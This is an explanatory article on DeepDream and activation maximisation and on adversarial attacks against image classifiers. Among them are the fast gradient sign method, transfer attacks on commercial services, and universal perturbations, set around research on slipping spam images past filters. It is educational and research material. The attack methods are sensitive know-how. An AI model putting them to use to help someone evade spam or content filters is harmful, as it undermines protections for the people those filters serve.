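# DeepDream, a classifier's natural features, and the disguise of adversarial images

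## Background: image classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

DeepDream, published by Google engineers in 2015, is a procedure for altering a picture so that chosen parts of a trained neural network respond to it more strongly. It began as a way of looking inside image classifiers. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers*, Phung and Stamp (2021) used it to produce patterns that a spam filter had learned from harmless images, then laid those patterns over spam images. Both uses depend on how a classifier computes its answer and on the gradient, a concept from calculus that attackers of classifiers also use.

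### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck", or just "spam" and "not spam". The program receives the picture as a block of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high is therefore 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs rescale that to a range from 0 to 1.

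The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which compute in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for the input image.

In a convolutional network, most neurons receive only a small patch of the picture. Each layer applies filters, which are small blocks of weights. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a 2025 Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues, gives the example of a filter measuring 5 pixels by 5 pixels by 3 colours. The filter slides across the whole picture, and at each position it multiplies the 75 pixel values in that patch by its 75 weights, then adds up the results and a constant. On a 32-by-32 picture it fits in 28 positions across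 and 28 down, so it produces a 28-by-28 grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs and how strongly. Six filters produce six grids, or channels. The next layer slides its own filters over this stack of grids, so each of its neurons depends on a wider patch of the original picture. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives every number from the layer before, and the last of them gives one score per class.

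The filters are learned during training rather than written by hand. In the first layer, they mostly match edges at particular angles and contrasts between opposing colours. Filters in deeper layers are harder to picture, but Li and colleagues report that they tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes and letters.

A multi-layer perceptron is an older and simpler design that has only fully connected layers. It stretches the picture into one long list and gives every first-layer neuron a separate weight for every number in the list. This loses the information about which pixels are neighbours. Each first-layer neuron becomes a template for the whole picture, and a pattern learned in the top left corner does not carry over to the bottom right. The design also needs far more weights. For a 32-by-32 colour picture, 100 such neurons need 307,200 weights, while the six filters above need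 450 (not counting constants). Phung and Stamp attacked spam filters of both designs. According to Li and colleagues, a third design, the transformer, has dominated computer vision since 2021.

The raw class scores, also called logits, can be any numbers. A last step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives about 0.88 and 0.12. People read the softmax outputs as probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the largest one.

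### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. "Differentiable" means that we can calculate how fast a score would rise or fall if any given pixel became very slightly brighter. Together, these rates form the image gradient, which has the same shape as the image, with one number per pixel value. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the layers.

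If a picture has three grey pixels with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the gradient of its "cat" score is (2, −1, 0.5), then brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.01. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that using the gradient this way replaces a very complicated function with a straight-line approximation that is good only near the original picture. Moving further therefore means taking a small step, computing a new gradient, and stepping again. Doing this to raise a score is called gradient ascent.

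Training also uses gradients. A loss (or cost) function measures how far the network's output for a labelled picture is from the right answer. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, leaving the pictures unchanged. DeepDream and the attacks described below keep the trained weights fixed and change the picture instead.

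The choice of which output to raise affects the picture. Simonyan and colleagues used ascent to generate a picture typical of a given class, and they raised the class's raw score instead of its softmax probability. The probability of "cat" can rise because the "cat" score rises or because the scores of all the other classes fall, and in the second case the picture need not contain any more cat than before. They also tried raising the probability, but the results were visually poor.

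### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Many definitions add that the altered input must stay close to the original, ideally so close that a person notices no change. These two conditions are best kept separate, because a clearly visible pattern laid over a spam image can still change the classifier's label.

Adversarial examples are older than the current networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to work that includes attacks on spam filters in 2004. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a label they had chosen, while keeping every pixel inside its valid range. For every network they studied, they found such a change for every sample they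 tried, and it was usually hard to see. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, and random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The two are the same for a spam filter with only two labels, because the only mistake it can make on a spam image is to label it harmless.

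Two distances are commonly used to measure how close two pictures are. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, found by squaring the change in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single pixel. If the three-pixel picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), the changes are 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, so the L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 and the L-infinity distance is 0.2. If instead only the first pixel changes, from 0.2 to 0.5, the L2 distance is still 0.3, but the L-infinity distance rises to 0.3.

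Any such figure depends on the units. An L2 distance of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The L2 distance also grows with the number of pixels, so changing every pixel of a 400-by-400 grey picture by 10 grey levels gives a distance of 4,000. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both distances in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but say that neither is a perfect measure of what looks similar to a person.

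### The fast gradient sign formula

The simplest way to make an adversarial example takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed it under the name fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and y is the correct label for x. θ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed. J is the loss used in training, so J(θ, x, y) is large when the network does badly on this picture. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, whatever its size. ε is a small number that sets how much each pixel changes.

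If the gradient of the loss for the three-pixel picture is (0.8, −0.1, 0.3), the signs are (+1, −1, +1), and with ε = 0.1 the picture becomes (0.3, 0.4, 1.0). Any value outside the valid range is clipped to the nearest end of that range. The second pixel moves as far as the first, even though it has little influence on the loss. This makes sense under an L-infinity limit, because each pixel can move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. On the straight-line approximation, the loss therefore increases most when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction that raises it.

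Phung and Stamp call y "the target label", but in machine learning "target" often means the correct label rather than the one an attacker wants. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t uses a different version, given by Carlini and Wagner, which replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for t goes down. A common refinement takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient at each one.

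Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small step is enough because small changes to many pixels add up. Consider a single neuron that takes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. With ε and m both at 0.01, the sum grows by 0.0003 for three pixels and by 16 for the 160,000 pixels of a 400-by-400 grey picture, though each pixel still moves by only 0.01. Real networks are not single weighted sums, but they argue that real networks behave enough like them for the step to work. In one demonstration, pixel changes the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record were enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network, gave to a photograph.

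### Attacking a network one cannot inspect

To use the formula, an attacker has to compute the gradient, which requires the network's weights. An attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its weights, has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit pictures and see the classifier's answers. NIST calls everything in between grey-box access, such as knowing the network's design but not its weights. A spammer trying to get past someone else's filter would normally have close to black-box access.

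The usual way round this is transfer. The attacker trains a network, called a surrogate or substitute, uses full access to it to make adversarial examples, and sends those to the real target in the hope that they work there too. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this to commercial services in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They submitted a small set of pictures to the service for labelling, trained a substitute on the labels, used its gradients to choose new pictures to submit, and repeated the process several times. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the resulting adversarial examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89% respectively.

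Transfer is not always this successful. When Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial digits between six small models, the error rate on the receiving model ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Their examples used very small changes, which probably made transfer harder. Still, success against a surrogate is weak evidence that an adversarial example will fool a particular target.

All the attacks so far compute a new change for each picture. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors when added to many different pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) require that the size of such a pattern v stay under a set limit, and that for most pictures x the label of x + v differ from the label of x. To build v, their program goes through a set of pictures. Whenever the current v fails to change a picture's label,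 the program finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to v, and shrinks v back under the limit if necessary.

They tested the patterns on six networks, using 50,000 photographs that had played no part in making them. The patterns changed no pixel by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, yet they changed the label for between 78% and 94% of the photographs. A pattern made for one network and tried on another changed between 39% and 74% of labels. These figures are fooling rates, the share of pictures whose label changes. They differ slightly from error rates, because a picture that was mislabelled to begin with may change to the right label and still count. The method would appeal to a spammer because the heavy computation happens only once, and the pattern can then simply be added to each new image.

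A class activation map is a heat map of the regions of a picture that contributed most to a classifier's score for a given class. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, *Grad-CAM*, 2016) makes one from the last convolutional layer. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the weighted channels together and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse grid that is stretched over the picture.

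A fast gradient sign step adds faint speckle that means nothing to a person. DeepDream also follows gradients, but it produces patterns that people can see and sometimes name. That suggests a different kind of attack, in which the added material resembles what the classifier learned from ordinary pictures. Can someone add features to a picture that the classifier associates with a harmless class, and would that hide anything from the classifier or from a person?

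## How DeepDream works and what its images look like

Adding a classifier's own patterns to a picture requires first getting them out of the classifier. People can't find the patterns by reading the weights, because there are millions of weights and a single one means nothing to a person. DeepDream makes the patterns visible by drawing them into a picture. The general method, activation maximisation, is six years older than DeepDream.

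### Activation maximisation

Write a(x) for the activation of one neuron when the network receives the picture x. Activation maximisation looks for the picture that makes this number as large as possible, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write as

x* = arg max a(x)

No program can try every picture. It starts from one picture instead, and repeats the update

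x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here ∂a/∂x is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and η is a small number that sets the step size. This is ordinary gradient ascent. It climbs to a peak near the starting picture, which may not be the highest one.

An obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to look up the training pictures that activate it most. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues noted that it is unclear how many of these pictures to keep and that it can be hard to tell what they have in common. They saw no need to restrict the search to existing pictures, so they computed new ones by gradient ascent and called the method activation maximization.

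Their version holds the length of x fixed, meaning its L2 distance from an all-zero picture. A first-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of pixels, so doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, and without a limit on length there would be no maximum. With the length fixed, the best picture for such a neuron is its own filter, scaled to the permitted length. Deeper neurons have no such direct solution, so the program has to use gradient ascent.

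Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of three-layer network, using handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and photograph patches of 12 by 12. For each neuron, they started from random pixels nine times. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a deep neuron can have more than one peak. These pictures were very small, though, and later work on larger networks found neurons with several quite different peaks.

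Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a large convolutional network with 1,000 classes. They penalised the length of the picture instead of fixing it, so their program maximised S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S is the raw score of the chosen class, ‖x‖ is the length and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They started from a blank picture. The resulting images were ghostly composites of several aspects of the class.

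### From a chosen class to "more of it"

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described two uses of the same ascent in the blog post *Inceptionism*, published on 18 June. In one, they started from random noise and raised the network's output for "banana". That did not work well until they also required the picture to share some statistics with ordinary photographs, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values. In the other, they started from a photograph and, instead of naming a class, picked a layer and amplified whatever it had already detected: "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" This second use is what most people now mean by DeepDream.

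The difference lies in the number that the program tries to raise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list the main choices:

- **One output neuron.** The program raises the raw score of a single class, such as "banana". The user decides in advance what should appear.
- **One channel.** The program raises the activations in one filter's grid, at every position together. The filter's pattern then tends to spread over the whole picture. The user chooses a filter but may not know beforehand what it responds to.
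- **A whole layer.** The program raises the squares of all the activations in a layer, across every channel and position. The user chooses only the depth, and the starting picture decides which patterns grow.

The released code uses the whole-layer objective. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published it on 1 July with a second post, *DeepDream*, and Google's *deepdream* repository held it until the company archived the project in December 2023. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, describes the process as maximising the L2 norm, or length, of a layer's activations. The line that does this is very short. It copies the activations into the place where backpropagation expects the gradient of the objective. The gradient with respect to each activation aᵢ is therefore aᵢ itself, and the function with that gradient is

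L(x) = ½ (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) = ½ ‖a(x)‖²

Strictly speaking, the code maximises half the squared length. This produces the same pictures as maximising the length, because the two gradients point the same way and the program rescales every step.

The squares matter more. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∂L/∂x = a₁ · ∂a₁/∂x + a₂ · ∂a₂/∂x + … + aₙ · ∂aₙ/∂x

Each step changes the picture in the directions that would excite each neuron further, weighting each neuron by its current activation. Take a layer of three neurons with activations 4, 1 and 0. Raising the first by 0.1 adds 0.405 to L, while raising the second by 0.1 adds only 0.105. The third has no influence on this step. Strong responses therefore grow fastest, and the next step weights them even more heavily. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe this feedback with the example of a cloud that looks slightly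 like a bird. Each pass makes it more bird-like, until a detailed bird appears.

Not every program called DeepDream does this. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial raises the plain average of the activations, so a neuron at 4 counts no more than a neuron at 1. Someone comparing two sets of dreamed images should check which objective produced each.

### One step

The original DeepDream code runs GoogLeNet, the network used in the fast gradient sign demonstration. By default, it uses a layer halfway up the network.

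1. The program shifts the picture by a random amount, up to 32 pixels horizontally and up to 32 vertically. Pixels that leave one edge come back in at the opposite edge.
2. It runs the picture forward through the network as far as the chosen layer and stops there. It never computes a class score.
3. It sets the gradient at that layer equal to the activations and runs backpropagation down to the pixels, which gives the image gradient g.
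4. It divides g by the average of its absolute values, multiplies by 1.5 and adds the result to the picture.
5. It shifts the picture back.
6. It clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 255.

The random shift, often called jitter, keeps the program from building a pattern that excites the layer only at one exact alignment of pixels. Over many steps, the patterns that remain also excite the layer in slightly different positions.

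The division in the fourth step keeps the average change the same from step to step. Suppose three pixels have the gradient (0.8, −0.1, 0.3), as in the fast gradient sign example. The average absolute value is 0.4, so the program multiplies everything by 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75, and the pixels move by 3.0, −0.375 and 1.125 grey levels, an average movement of 1.5. DeepDream keeps the gradient's proportions, so the pixels that affect the layer most change most, whereas the fast gradient sign method would have moved all three by the same amount. Without the division, the size of a step would depend on the layer, since gradients can be far larger in one layer than in another.

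Nothing in the procedure keeps the result close to the original. Ten steps can change the average pixel value by up to 15 grey levels, and the full run has forty. By comparison, the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed no pixel by more than 10.

### Octaves

Repeating that step on a full-size photograph produces noisy images that look low in resolution and have patterns all of the same size, according to the TensorFlow tutorial. The patterns are the same size because a neuron in a given layer of a convolutional network responds to a patch with a fixed width in pixels, so it can only produce patterns of about that width.

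The remedy is to run the ascent on a small copy of the photograph first and then on larger ones. The code calls these sizes octaves. By default there are four, each 1.4 times as wide as the one before, with ten steps at each. The notebook's example is a photograph of the sky, 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high:

| Octave | Width in pixels | Steps | Total steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 | 10 | 10 |
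| 2 | 522 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 731 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 10 | 40 |

An eye that forms in the 373-pixel copy ends up about 2.7 times as wide in the finished picture as one the same neurons produce at full size. Later octaves fill in the large shapes with smaller ones, which produces the characteristic look of eyes within eyes.

Enlarging a small picture blurs it, so the code enlarges only what the ascent has added to the photograph. After each octave, it subtracts the photograph from the result to isolate these changes. It then enlarges them, adds them to a sharp copy of the photograph at the next size, and continues the ascent.

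A later version by the programmer fchollet (2016), *Deep Dream*, an example for the software library Keras, prints its progress as it runs. It runs three octaves of 20 steps each, increasing a weighted sum of the average squared activations of four layers, with the deepest layer weighted most. In the first octave this sum rises from 0.45 to 5.69. It drops to 1.11 when the program enlarges the picture, then climbs to 8.30 in the second octave. After the next enlargement it starts at 1.27 and finishes at 9.10. The patterns evidently lose much of their effect on the same layers once they are larger and smoother, and each new octave must add finer detail on top of them.

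The notebook also runs DeepDream repeatedly on its own output, zooming in by about 5% each time, for a hundred rounds. After a while the original sky no longer affects the result, and random noise would work just as well as a starting image. Some patterns keep coming back, which the notebook compares to basins that many different paths run down into.

### What appears, and why

The choice of layer has the most visible effect on the image. Amplifying the edge detectors in the low layers covers a photograph in strokes and ornament. In the notebook's low-layer example, the sky looks like an impressionist painting. Higher layers bring out eyes, faces and sometimes entire animals or buildings.

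Pictures that start from noise are better evidence about a layer than dreamed photographs, where it is hard to separate what the layer contributes from what the photograph does. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, made such pictures from noise for single channels throughout MobileNet, a small convolutional network. The early channels produced edges and fine gratings, the middle ones honeycombs, grids and spirals, and the late ones fur, eyes and shapes that resemble flowers or faces. People had reported the same order from dreamed photographs ten years earlier.

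The photograph matters because the ascent strengthens responses that already exist. Mordvintsev and colleagues noticed that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The objective explains this fairly well. A horizon probably weakly activates neurons that respond to towers, because towers in the training pictures also stand against the sky. Those neurons then influence how the picture changes, while neurons for fish, with activations at or near zero, have little effect.

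The features that can appear in a DeepDream image depend on the network's training pictures. One of the networks in *Inceptionism* was trained mostly on pictures of animals, and it filled a cloudy sky with them. Its neurons mostly detected animal parts, so the ascent could amplify only those kinds of features. Some of the creatures in the clouds combined parts of different animals, and the team gave them names such as "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish". The whole-layer objective doesn't reward a complete or consistent body. A snout that excites one group of neurons and a shell that excites another both raise the total, whether or not they belong together. When the team started from noise instead, using a network trained on photographs of places, the results resembled architecture.

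The best-known result in the post came from the class objective and used no photograph. When the team generated pictures for "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the training images had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label. If arms and dumbbells always occur together, an arm is good evidence for a dumbbell, so the ascent produces both. The features a network learns for a class therefore need not be features of the thing the class is named after. A person would not list a forearm as a typical feature of a dumbbell, and this mismatch is useful to someone checking a classifier for such mistakes.

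### Newer networks

Activation maximisation needs only a gradient from the network, so it also works on designs that did not exist in 2015. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It has no filters sliding over the picture, so it has no channels like those of a convolutional network. Zhu and Cangelosi used the nearest equivalent, the numbers at one fixed position in the lists, combined over all the patches.

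Zhu and Cangelosi compared one vision transformer with three convolutional networks, using 1,000 ascent steps for each picture. For "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spotted patterns, but the transformer's were more diffuse, with no clear outlines. They attribute this to the way a transformer mixes information from the whole picture. However, the transformer was also by far the largest of the four, with about 86 million weights against 4 million for MobileNet, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of design from that of size. They also compared the pictures by eye.

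Other recent work changes the target of the ascent. Single neurons are often poor targets because many respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to separate such mixtures. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given picture, from which it can approximately rebuild the original activations. Each entry is called a feature and ideally responds to one kind of thing. In a blind comparison, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found such features consistently easier for people to interpret than raw neurons. However, the participants saw real pictures that activated the features, not pictures made by ascent.

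To visualise a feature, the program treats that feature's entry in the list as a(x) and climbs as before. Flovik (2025) did this in *SALVE* for a "golf ball" feature in ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The picture began as noise, then developed round shapes, and ended as recognisable golf balls.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on three vision transformers together, so that each feature has the same index in all three. They could then generate a picture of the same feature from each network and compare the results. Features for curves, crosses and keypads gave plausible pictures in all three networks, though the simpler patterns were noticeably larger in DINOv2. A feature that responded to brown grass in real photographs produced pictures containing birds for some of the networks, much as the dumbbell had come with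 an arm, so separating features better evidently does not remove that problem.

Researchers have also applied the ascent to models other than classifiers. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) starts from plain grey and makes pictures for a model that handles both images and text. Its method resembles octaves and jitter, except that it adjusts the layers of detail at all sizes together instead of one after another. *ADAPT* (2026) applies the idea to language models, searching for a prompt that activates a chosen feature. Small steps along a gradient are not enough for this, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can.

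The recent work most similar to DeepDream is *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026), which applied the ascent to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many stages. The program adjusts the generator's compressed version of a picture, then decodes it into a viewable one. One raw channel produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Sparse autoencoder features gave better results. One produced human figures, and another produced strokes running from top left to bottom right. The training pictures that activated this second feature had no object or texture in common, and their shared diagonal layout was hard to notice without the generated picture.

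These are selected examples from one layer of one model, again judged by eye. A high activation doesn't guarantee a good picture either. The channel with the paws and feathers reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but still showed no single recognisable thing. The starting picture was essential. Szokalski and Modrzejewski made it by running the generator with the target feature boosted. When they started from random noise instead, the ascent ended in noise for every channel and feature they tried.

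## Why the same ascent gives noise in one case and objects in another

DeepDream and a targeted adversarial attack run nearly the same program, yet DeepDream produces eyes and dogs while the attack adds speckle. The two procedures can even coincide, since raising a wrong class's score from a starting photograph, with no limit on how much the photograph may change, is both activation maximisation and a targeted attack. Gradient ascent alone therefore can't explain why the results look so different.

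### Dreaming and attacking compared

| | DeepDream (released code) | Typical targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Any picture | The picture to be mislabelled |
| Number to raise | Squared activations of a middle layer | Score or probability of the wrong label |
| Size limit | Valid pixel values only | Often 8 grey levels per pixel |
| Steps | 40, over four image sizes | One large step or many small ones |
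| Image prior | Random shifts and octaves | None |

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives 8 grey levels as the most common limit for small colour pictures. An image prior is any constraint that keeps an optimised picture statistically close to ordinary ones.

The starting image doesn't determine whether the ascent gives noise or objects. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and got bananas once they added a prior. Salvatore and colleagues also started from random pixels but used no prior. Their program raised the logarithm of a class's probability, kept every pixel in its valid range, and stopped when the probability passed 90%. They ran it on 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and nearly all the results looked like noise.

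Allowing a larger change to the image doesn't produce objects either, even over many steps. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, raised the score of a wrong class while allowing an L2 distance of up to 40 from the original photograph, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, that distance changes each pixel value by about 26 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is easy to see. With an ordinary network, the result was a grainy version of the photograph with no coherent features of the chosen class.

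The choice of what to raise matters less than one might expect. Raising a class score produced both the bananas and the grainy photographs. Later attacks produced adversarial patterns by raising whole layers of activations, as DeepDream does.

The remaining difference is the image prior, which matters most for an ordinary classifier. The size limit comes second, because a picture that satisfies the prior usually has to change much more before the network responds.

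### Why noise is cheap

A weighted sum like the one Goodfellow and colleagues used shows what smoothness costs. Take a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels and a score that adds up its 10,000 weighted pixel values. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, with random signs. If each pixel moves by one grey level (1/255) in the direction of its own weight, the score gains

10,000 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.39

Now require smoothness, in a crude form: the picture consists of blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, and all the pixels in a block must change by the same amount. Within a block, about half the weights are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The sum of 100 random signs is typically about 8 in size, not 100. Each block therefore has a combined weight of about 0.08, and the best change of one grey level gains

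100 × 0.08 × 1/255 ≈ 0.03

Matching the first gain takes a change about 12.6 times as large. Bigger blocks make it worse:

| Pixels that must change together | Gain from one grey level | Grey levels needed to gain 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.031 | 12.6 |
| 20 by 20 | 0.016 | 25 |
| 100 by 100 | 0.003 | 125 |

A person won't notice one grey level of speckle, but will notice blocks that are 13 levels too bright or too dark. Requiring smoothness therefore makes the change visible. Under a limit of 8 grey levels, speckle can raise this score by 3.1 and blocks by only 0.25, so an attack under that limit will use speckle.

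Real networks don't have random weights, and their gradients contain some smooth structure. Restricting the ascent to smooth changes therefore weakens it less than in this example, though how much less depends on the network.

Salvatore and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting dimensions. For each class, they consider the set of all images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% probability. They estimate in how many independent directions the images in this set vary, using the participation ratio

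d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance along one of D perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in all directions, d equals D. If they vary in only one, d is 1.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. For an ordinary network the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. On this account, the images that a network confidently calls "cat" fill nearly the whole space of possible pictures, and almost none of them look like cats. An ascent from any starting point will soon reach one of these images, and nothing then directs it towards a recognisable cat.

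Every sample behind the figure of 3,060 began as random pixels, and the program stopped as soon as it reached 90%. If it hardly had to change the pixels, the samples would still be close to random noise, which varies in every direction anyway. The count therefore partly repeats the finding that noise is always nearby, but it is still good evidence of what an unconstrained ascent will produce.

### Constraining the image

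One way to get objects is to make noise harder to reach. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, described several kinds of visualisation as a single problem. Leaving out a scaling constant, their program looks for the picture x that minimises

R(x) − C · ⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩

Φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations, and Φ₀ is a list of weights that set how much each activation counts. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. R(x) is the image prior, which here penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, among other things, and C sets the balance between the prior and the weighted sum.

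Putting a weight of 1 on one neuron and 0 on the rest gives ordinary activation maximisation. If the weights are instead the activations that a photograph produces, the program exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in the photograph, much as DeepDream does, although DeepDream updates the weights at every step while Mahendran and Vedaldi keep them fixed. They use the same prior in both cases, and they also adopted DeepDream's random shifts, which gave larger and crisper structures for a "tree frog" neuron.

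A more recent method needs no explicit penalty. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write the picture as a sum of components of different sizes:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is a colour picture of r by r pixels, with r from 1 to 224. The program enlarges them all to 224 by 224 and adds them up. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the finished picture always has valid values between 0 and 1. The ascent adjusts all the Pᵣ at once.

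The experiments use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and the lists for a matching picture and text point in similar directions. The ascent raises the cosine of the angle between the picture's list and the list for a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". At each of the 100 steps, the program averages the gradient over three versions of CLIP and over 32 copies of the picture with different random shifts and added noise.

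The formula changes how fast different patterns grow. It doesn't rule out noise, because the largest component has as many pixels as the finished picture and could hold any speckle by itself. If the program in the weighted-sum example has one adjustable number for each 10-by-10 block as well as one for each pixel, the gradient for a single pixel's number is 0.01. The gradient for a block's number is the sum of the weights in the block, typically about 0.08. In one step of gradient ascent, the block component therefore moves every pixel about eight times as far as the pixel component does. Coarse patterns grow faster at first, even though speckle raises the sum more for a change of the same size. This may be much of the reason the method works, though Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of it.

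They tested the parts of the method by removing them. When the program adjusted the pixels directly, it produced a typical adversarial pattern. Adding the random shifts, the noise and the averaging over three networks gave the picture some structure but didn't make it coherent. A natural-looking picture appeared only with the components of different sizes. All three versions used CLIP and gradient ascent, so the prior must account for the difference. However, the comparison consists of one picture per version, and readers have to judge it by eye.

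Salvatore and colleagues ran plain ascent on one of the same CLIP designs, which provides a useful check. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. Plain ascent reached 0.6 with pictures that looked like noise, and it did just as well when the description was a string of meaningless letters.

Fort and Whitaker also measured the spectrum of a generated picture. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. In ordinary photographs, the power of the waves falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the number of cycles across the picture, so waves twice as fine have a quarter of the power. Random pixels have the same power at every f. The generated picture followed the 1/f² rule closely. This confirms that it balances coarse and fine detail as a photograph does, but not that it contains objects,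 since a picture of random clouds can have the same spectrum.

A prior also doesn't guarantee that people will recognise the result. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* applied the method to more than 100 concepts in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and used GPT-5 to identify what each picture showed. For pictures made from the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons when it was given the category. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals. Many of the pictures it recognised would not be easy for a person to identify, and some had the concept written in them as text. GPT-5 recognised almost none of the pictures made from layers 15 and 20. The prior was the same in every layer, so the result evidently depends on the network as well.

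### Changing the classifier

The other way to get objects is to leave the picture free and train the classifier differently. In adversarial training, the training program first attacks each picture and then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the attacked picture right:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As before, J is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. The inner maximization finds the worst change δ within a size limit ε. In practice, the program approximates it with a few steps of gradient ascent.

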